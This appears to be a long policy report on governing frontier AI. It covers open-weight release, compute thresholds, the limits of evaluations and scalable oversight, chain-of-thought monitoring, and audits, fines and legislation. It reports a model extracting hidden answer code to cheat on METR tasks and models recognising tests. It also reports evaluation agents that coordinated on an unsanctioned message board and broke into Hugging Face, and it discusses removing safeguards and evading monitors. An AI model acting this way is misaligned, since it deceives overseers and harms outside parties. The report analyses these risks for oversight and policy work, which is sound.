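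Ord expected open-weight models to become less dangerous if their users had to pay for large amounts of inference. At AISI's prices, that cost seems to be only a small barrier, at least for hacking. A long attempt to attack a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. The open-weight models did not get as far as the best closed ones, but an attacker could afford many attempts at those prices.

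### Public weights cannot be recalled

A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use a model, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses those options. AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and in its tests the safeguards on recent open models were barely an obstacle. Many users also don't need a data centre. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

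Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this kind of alteration. Some train a model to resist later retraining, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that such defences could fail after small changes to the attack. A more promising method removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for text related to biological threats. Their models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, far more than earlier defences had. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The method also suits cybersecurity less well, because the skills used to attack software are largely the same as those used to write and repair it.

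None of this makes open release a bad idea for most models. AISI lists benefits including private hosting, lower costs, and safety research that requires access to the weights.

### Moving the line

Lowering a compute threshold over time would keep it tied to the same level of ability. With *g* at 3, the EU would have to cut its threshold by a factor of ten roughly every two years. Each cut would cover more start-ups and academics, and the regulator would need more staff to supervise them. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

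Raising the threshold keeps the list of regulated models short. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Heim and Koessler think the wording of the AI Act also favours raising the threshold as the frontier advances, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They describe a threshold that adjusts automatically to stay at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

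A threshold that rises automatically with the largest training runs exempts increasingly capable models. If those runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold would be 125 times higher after three years. If *g* is 3, algorithms would also be 27 times as efficient by then. The most capable exempt model would therefore match one trained using the original algorithms and over 3,000 times the original threshold's computation. That is acceptable only if the original threshold was far too cautious, or if society's defences have improved just as quickly.

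Delay is also a problem. The Commission planned to brief member states on its thinking in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to any update. These seven months are about as long as the lag between closed and open models in hacking ability. The delay occurred even though the Commission can act without a new law, whereas California's legislature would have to pass one.

A rule could base its threshold on a model's capabilities, which are closer to what lawmakers care about, but capability tests come too late to serve as the first filter. Heim and Koessler also suggest counting users, since a fault in a widely used model affects more people. However, the number of users is unknown before release, and a model that only one terrorist group uses could still be very dangerous.

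California's revenue test uses a figure that accountants already produce, and it places the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with a large investment and few sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and still not have to publish a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged a related gap when it wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could require more legislation.

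A sensible approach would probably use a computation threshold to identify most of the models that need testing, and let a regulator add others based on evidence of what they can do. The EU can already do both, but neither would do much about a dangerous open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Preparing for what gets through

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely much less on keeping AI from spreading. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm regardless of who has the technology. They think restrictions would be very hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also argue that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards, so a single leak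 could expose people who had no other protection.

They also think defences often work better close to the harm. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for suspicious senders and links. Governments can protect against engineered diseases by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures also help against criminals who don't use AI, and they don't depend on estimating *g* correctly.

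Defenders can use the same models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

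Recent evidence supports Papadatos on the importance of speed. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had already repaired the flaws, but publishing the repairs gave attackers the information they needed. They could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, but a hospital with old equipment may have to test each update before installing it, or may have no update to install.

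Restricting access to AI models can support resilience by giving defenders time to prepare. Six months of early access to the best closed models could help a software company find and fix many of the worst flaws in its products, though the fixes would protect only customers who install them. The same head start would help much less against an engineered disease. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even when the defender has a better model. New vaccines, protective equipment and hospital capacity also usually take longer than six months to provide. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to restrict models that could help design a pathogen, and to start building defences well before any model can do so.

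## How testing and supervision weaken as systems overtake their supervisors

Before a government can restrict models that could help design a pathogen, someone has to identify them. Developers and outside testers try to do this by evaluating models before release. After release, people and other AI systems supervise the models as they work. Both checks become less reliable as models improve, only partly because of the capability gap between models and their supervisors.

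### What a failed test proves

To learn whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, testers identify the steps a novice would fail at and test the model on tasks based on them. They compare its results with the capability threshold in the company's safety framework. If the model falls below the threshold, the company argues that the model can't help a novice much and releases it with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise, the framework's stronger requirements apply.

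A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence of what it can do than a success, because better prompts or more attempts might have changed the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is usually a lower bound on the worst the model could do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 0.3% of the time, it has about a 74% chance of failing all of 100 test attempts, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

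Developers can respond to an unclear test result by assuming that the model is dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did this in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon, so they added stronger safeguards. That was prudent, but it made the public more dependent on safeguards that are also imperfect. The same update found that attackers using malicious prompts could still get past models' defences about half the time when given ten tries.

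### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to models. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

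METR can only locate the 50% point if the model fails enough of the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, its 50% point is longer than almost any task METR has timed, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

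Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR got very different horizons depending on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
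|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

The longest of these figures, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If a law had required stronger controls for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered Sol would have depended on how cheating was treated. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

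Testers can write harder tasks. METR published a new version of its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where they also warn that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But if horizons keep doubling every four months, as they did on METR's original chart, tasks ten times as long will stay hard enough for only about 13 months. Preparing the tasks will use up part of that time, since timing a professional on a month-long task takes at least a month.

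A model that reaches the ceiling of this suite has not overtaken people at everything. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models manage much shorter tasks in real work, where goals are messier. He is probably right that many people read too much into METR's chart. But his evidence is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in worked, much as METR's software can check whether a model has completed a task.

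### When the model recognises the test

Testers also want to know how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it ignores limits on what it may do. Their results are useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rule in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 0.2% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

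Models' ability to recognise tests has already undermined real evaluations. Casper and Mindermann describe how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model's output often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the test results could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. Apollo could detect the problem because it appeared in the model's output, but an evaluator could miss it and report no concerns if a model recognised tests without mentioning them.

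Artificial tasks often contain clues that they are tests, such as an oddly tidy set of files. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the clues, making tests harder to game and watching for suspicious behaviour during them. But developers want models to notice small details and infer what situation they are in, because those skills make a model more useful, and the same skills help it recognise a test.

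### When the result goes out of date

Even a correct finding that a model can't do something applies only to that model with the tools the testers gave it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using the benchmark's standard software. With more specialised supporting software, it scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A tester who used only the standard software would have greatly underestimated what OpenAI could do with the model.

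Testers can deal with this by stating when their findings stop applying. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that models developed incrementally from it were unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from copying themselves beyond human control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the finding still applied. It found no relevant change in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, and measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. A larger change would have called for a new assessment.

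A new assessment has to fit between the end of a model's training and its launch. In September 2026, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It asked only whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. It did not assess whether the model was aligned or whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, so its result was not a general approval.

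### Weaker judges for stronger systems

Supervisors of a deployed model have to judge work they might not be able to do themselves. In scalable oversight, weaker or equally capable judges supervise stronger systems with help from AI. This approach relies on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with a crossword. If checking is hard too, an AI assistant can list possible mistakes or split the work into smaller pieces. In another method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and the judge decides which is right.

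Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success changes as the system it oversees gets stronger. They set up games between an overseer and an opponent and gave the models Elo ratings, the scores that chess players use. If the opponent's rating in a game is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

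1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it about 9%.

The researchers took each AI system's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two systems' answers. They also rated how well each system played each role in each game. In their model, general ability makes no difference until a system is good enough to play at all. Its game rating then rises steadily until it plays so well that more intelligence can't help, as happens in noughts and crosses. The slope can differ between overseers and opponents, so the same gap in general ability can matter a lot in one game and little in another.

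They estimated how often an overseer would succeed with a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

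Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest score, but it is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

Other results from the study are more encouraging. In the main debate experiment, judges did better as they became more capable, and they were not fooled more often by more capable debaters. Improving the judge could keep helping even against very persuasive debaters. In the code game, stronger opponents were no better at hiding a working fault. They won more often mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked.

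Some debate experiments have gone better. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. But these judges lacked information more than ability, and the debaters could show them quotations that software had checked against the story. Debate may help much less when a judge has all the facts but cannot follow the argument.

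These games are all simpler than real supervision, and the opponents in the study by Engels and colleagues deceived only because the researchers told them to. Real overseers may also have flaws. Casper and Mindermann note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, although nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are aligned. METR (2026) had one model look for signs that another was pursuing a second task alongside its official one. The monitoring model's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

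### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor who could not solve the problem may still be able to read that text and notice the model planning to cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

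Tomek Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), explain why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. On a hard problem, a current model needs the written text as a kind of working memory, so some of the important reasoning has to appear in words that people can read. On an easier problem, the model may tend to write its reasoning down without needing to. Monitoring should therefore work best against harmful acts that need a lot of planning.

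A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, however. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints they had slipped into questions, its reasoning mentioned them only 25% of the time on average. Although a stated plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Even this partial view of a model's reasoning may not last. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, and if nothing rewards readable reasoning, what the models write may drift away from ordinary language. New designs might do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. Developers could also ruin the method by training a model not to write suspicious things. Casper and Mindermann warn that a model trained this way may learn to disguise its reasoning, and the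 monitor would then report fewer problems while the misbehaviour continued.

A developer can avoid that last danger by using the reasoning only for monitoring and never as a target for training. That takes restraint, because training on the reasoning would make the warnings go away. Giving up a design that reasons without words would be harder still if it were cheaper or more capable, especially if competitors were using it. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and consider the result when deciding whether to train or release the model.

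### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

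Containment failed because the agents could communicate with one another and reach an outside company from inside the test. Detection also failed. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. By then, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could help investigate it but could no longer stop it.

Better isolation might well have prevented the incident, so it does not prove that the agents were too clever for any supervisor. Casper and Mindermann wrote the same month that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But there were too many messages and files for people to supervise the agents unaided. One person reading a message or file every minute would have needed about seven months of full-time work to read them all. OpenAI could have kept up only with automated monitors, which must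 themselves be reliable.

The number of agents also matters for predicting risk. If each agent had a small, independent chance of joining an attack, 700 of them would almost never join one together. But agents that share a model and can communicate may fail in the same way at the same time.

### When each generation builds the next

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people were still in control, but that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and most of the acceleration came from AI. METR's estimate is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast and notes that Anthropic removed from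 the public version most of the evidence METR found most convincing. If progress is speeding up, people have less time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next.

A series of AI overseers might help people keep up with more capable systems. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. This makes the capability gap at each step smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

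Under their formula, the benefit of adding intermediate overseers depends on the overseer's natural advantage and the gap in ability. Suppose a task gives an overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. If the opponent has 1,000 points more general ability, and each of those points is worth one point in the game, the overseer ends up 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps, with one model halfway, puts each overseer 300 points ahead. Each then succeeds 85% of the time, and both succeed 72% of the time. Six steps give the best result, 86%. But if the natural advantage is only 200 points and the gap is 500, even the best plan, with two steps, raises the chance of success only from 15% to 18%.

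The same multiplication applies when each generation of AI systems builds or checks the next. Let *r* be the probability that one generation passes on the intended controls, such as honest reporting and acceptance of correction, to its successor. If the steps are independent, the controls survive *n* generations with probability *r*^*n*.

| *r* | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
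| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Nobody knows the true value of *r*, but the table shows how reliable each step would have to be. Even with a 95% success rate per generation, the chance that the controls survive falls below half after 14 generations. That takes seven years if a new generation arrives every six months, but just over two years if one arrives every two months.

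The steps are unlikely to be independent, which can make the result better or worse. If the only danger is a flaw in the original method, with a 5% chance of ruining the first generation and no effect after that, the controls have a 95% chance of surviving any number of generations. Damage can also accumulate, because a slightly unreliable model may be worse at checking its successor. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each generation, the controls have only a 10% chance of surviving 20 generations, compared with 82% if it stays at 1%.

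Shared flaws also weaken the common strategy of using several safeguards at once, so that one catches what another misses. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous acts would together miss 0.1%. But if all three come from the same model and have the same blind spot, they could still miss 10%.

Outside correction can greatly change the result. Suppose *r* is 0.95, but people outside the process find and repair four out of five failures before the next generation begins. The chance of an unrepaired failure falls from 5% to 1% per generation, so the controls have an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations instead of 36%. If reviewers can also find older failures, the chance that the controls are intact need not keep falling. With a 5% failure rate, repairing half of the existing failures in each generation would keep the controls intact about 91% of the time in the long run.

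These benefits depend on reviewers knowing what the original controls were meant to do and having evidence that doesn't come only from the system under review. Reviewers also need to act before a failure causes irreversible harm. If each new model arrives before reviewers have finished checking the last one, they will miss more failures.

### Using AI for safety research

AI might also speed up the research needed to supervise it. In automated alignment research, AI systems suggest ways to make other systems behave as intended, test them and report what worked. Thousands of copies of such a system could try ideas that human researchers would never have time for.

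In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than the model that supplied the answers. An AI researcher could try many variations of this method and measure how much each one helped. This approach should work best on problems with a clear score.

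Burns and colleagues could measure success only because they already knew the right answers. Supervisors of a system that outperforms people at a task may not know them. An AI doing safety research could also learn to exploit the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, and produce a safety method that fails outside the experiment. Human researchers should therefore check promising methods on problems that the AI has not seen.

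METR's November results also suggest that AI is still weak at parts of safety research that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings could go out of date quickly, but for now AI appears to be speeding up model development more than the design of tests. Coding gives developers quick feedback, while it can take much longer to learn whether a new evaluation would catch a dangerous model.

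## Audits, penalties and the law

A test that finds a dangerous ability protects nobody if the developer can ignore the result. Lawmakers can attach a penalty to ignoring it. A company that weighs costs against benefits will obey when

*pF* > *G*,

where *F* is the penalty, *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the breach and punish it, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

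### How much a fine deters

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the 3% applies, which is about 11 days of revenue. If *p* is 0.5, the expected cost of a breach is about 5.5 days of revenue. Releasing a model a month early, without finishing its safety tests, could easily be worth more than that. To deter a gain worth 30 days of revenue with the same *p*, the fine would have to exceed 60 days of revenue, or about 16% of turnover.

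Even 5.5 days may be too high. The Act bases fines on the previous financial year's turnover, so a company whose revenue has since tripled risks less than four days of its current revenue. A probability of 0.5 is also generous, because someone has to notice the breach, prove it and be willing to punish it. If each step has a 70% chance, *p* is only 0.34. The willingness to punish depends partly on politics. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

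California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year earns that in about eight minutes. It would have to commit 1,950 violations to owe as much as it would under an EU fine of 3% of revenue. Even the smallest company that California can fine, with revenue just over $500 million a year, earns $1 million in about 18 hours.

Companies often behave better than the formula predicts, because many managers obey the law as a matter of course and a public finding of wrongdoing can drive away customers and staff. They can also behave worse. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out that many frontier developers already spend far more than they earn, so they might treat a fine as another business expense.

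Doubling *p* deters as much as doubling *F*, and a regulator can often double *p* without a new law. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has opened a secure inbox where engineers and contractors can report violations anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Commission is also drafting rules that would give it five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by stalling, but managers may not worry about a fine that comes a decade after they commit a breach.

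### Halt orders and liability

An order to stop selling a model can cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. If the Commission keeps its model off the market for six months, the developer loses about 36 days of total revenue, more than three times the maximum fine, and some customers may never return. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a single payment.

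A halt also ends the dangerous activity, whereas a rich company can pay a fine and carry on. It can take effect quickly, as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 did. But a halt hurts hospitals, banks and other customers that depend on the model. A regulator may hesitate to use such a heavy penalty, and developers that expect this will lower their estimate of *p*. Smaller steps, such as restricting one feature until the company repairs it, may be more believable.

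Liability law requires a developer to compensate the people it harms, so its costs rise with the damage and victims have a reason to investigate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two American bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents. Liability could work well for a break-in that leaves a clear trail, but it would work badly for an engineered pandemic, because victims might never trace the pathogen to a model and no company could pay for the damage. Since a developer cannot lose more than it owns, it has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.

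### The law in December 2026

The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict access to it and impose fines. In late August it began using the mildest of these powers by sending formal requests for information. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.) One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation.

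Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The doubt arises because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that the EU's code would therefore not cover models used only for a company's own research, although they are a major source of loss-of-control risk. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months without having to report on it to the EU.

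By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further request, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asking about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for staff who could check claims about training computation and test results.

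California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own promises, however weak or strong. It covers internal use better than the EU's law does, since large developers must report to the state on the risks of models they use internally. It does not require an outside audit. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that outline a framework for independent auditing of AI systems.

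New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach, including on internal use. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits. This can raise *p* considerably, because the state can learn that a company has ignored its framework without waiting for a leak or an accident. But auditors can catch problems with internal use only if they see models before launch.

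**Congress.** No comparable federal law exists. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require incident reports and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would close the gap in the EU's law, but only once the risk was imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

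An earlier draft from June set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the maximum, a year-long violation would cost the company earning $65 billion about two days of revenue. That is still small, but the fine grows each day the violation continues.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her party won both chambers in that month's elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte.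 President Trump could still veto the bill.

### Who audits the developer

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework or judge whether the framework is good enough, which is much harder and more important. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including during internal use. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, gives the cut-off for the very largest as revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years.

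Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. This gives skilled people access quickly, but the developer has little reason to fear them because it decides which model they see, how long they can study it and what they may publish, and it need not invite them back. Some evaluators refuse payment to protect their independence, but they still need the developer's permission to work. The White House accord leaves this arrangement in place.

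Government institutes do not depend on developers for income, and they can use secret information about weapons that no private firm should have. But in the United States and Britain they rely on developers' cooperation. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes the American testing agreements as voluntary, and an executive order in June 2026 only invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before a release. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. The EU has partly made up for this with a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

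Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a third design in *Regulatory Markets*. The government sets a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the result. A major advantage of this design is that methods can change without a new law. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations are a version of it.

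Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, which works for common harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax one's clients have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 95% chance. The government would probably see two clean records, although one regulator allows ten times as much risk. It would also have to inspect the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped they would supply.

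amuse on X fears that having only a handful of licensed regulators would create long queues that only established companies could afford. The bill would have a congressional watchdog study the market's capacity and independence every year. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, would have the government, rather than licensed regulators, review the most advanced models.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, with access to staff, internal systems and models in training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could notice a danger long before launch, which makes them the best answer to the problem of internal use. But they could also grow close to the people they are meant to check, and their findings may not be published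 in full. Anthropic made cuts to the public version of METR's November findings.

| Design | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator the developer chooses | Whatever the developer offers, often for days | Low, since the developer controls future work | High |
| Government institute | Voluntary in the US and Britain; compulsory for the EU's AI Office | High towards developers, lower towards ministers | Strong on weapons, harder to hire for AI |
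| Licensed private regulator | A condition of the law | Depends on how strictly the government polices licences | Potentially high, but few organisations exist |
| Embedded evaluator | Broadest and earliest | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | High, and improves with time inside |

These designs can work together. A law could require embedded evaluators, pay them from a levy on all developers and have them report to a government institute, so that the company they evaluated controlled neither their income nor their findings. Under any design, auditors need records made at the time. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that without such records and truly independent checks, oversight begins too late. If a developer deletes its agents' logs after a week, for example, an auditor has to rely mostly on what the staff remember.

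### Safety cases

Most of these rules let a developer proceed unless someone finds a problem. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe, and a reviewer decides whether the argument is good enough.

A developer might claim that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer would divide this claim into parts: that the model lacks certain knowledge, that filters would stop dangerous requests, and that nobody can steal the weights. Each part needs evidence, such as test results or a record of failed attacks. The reviewer then looks for gaps, for instance a test in which the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

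The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests. A regulator without proof of danger could not stop the release under an ordinary rule, whereas a safety-case rule would delay it.

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first is the easiest to check, but it stops being available as models improve. Developers then have to rely on the others, for which the science is much weaker. A strict regulator might find that no developer could make an adequate case for the most capable models. Opponents would call that a ban, while supporters would reply that a system shouldn't be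 released if nobody can make the case that it is safe.

The reviewer also needs a standard for acceptable risk. American aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI Frontiers contrasts this figure with the EU code, which lets each developer define acceptable risk. Without a common figure, a developer could argue well for a dangerously low standard.

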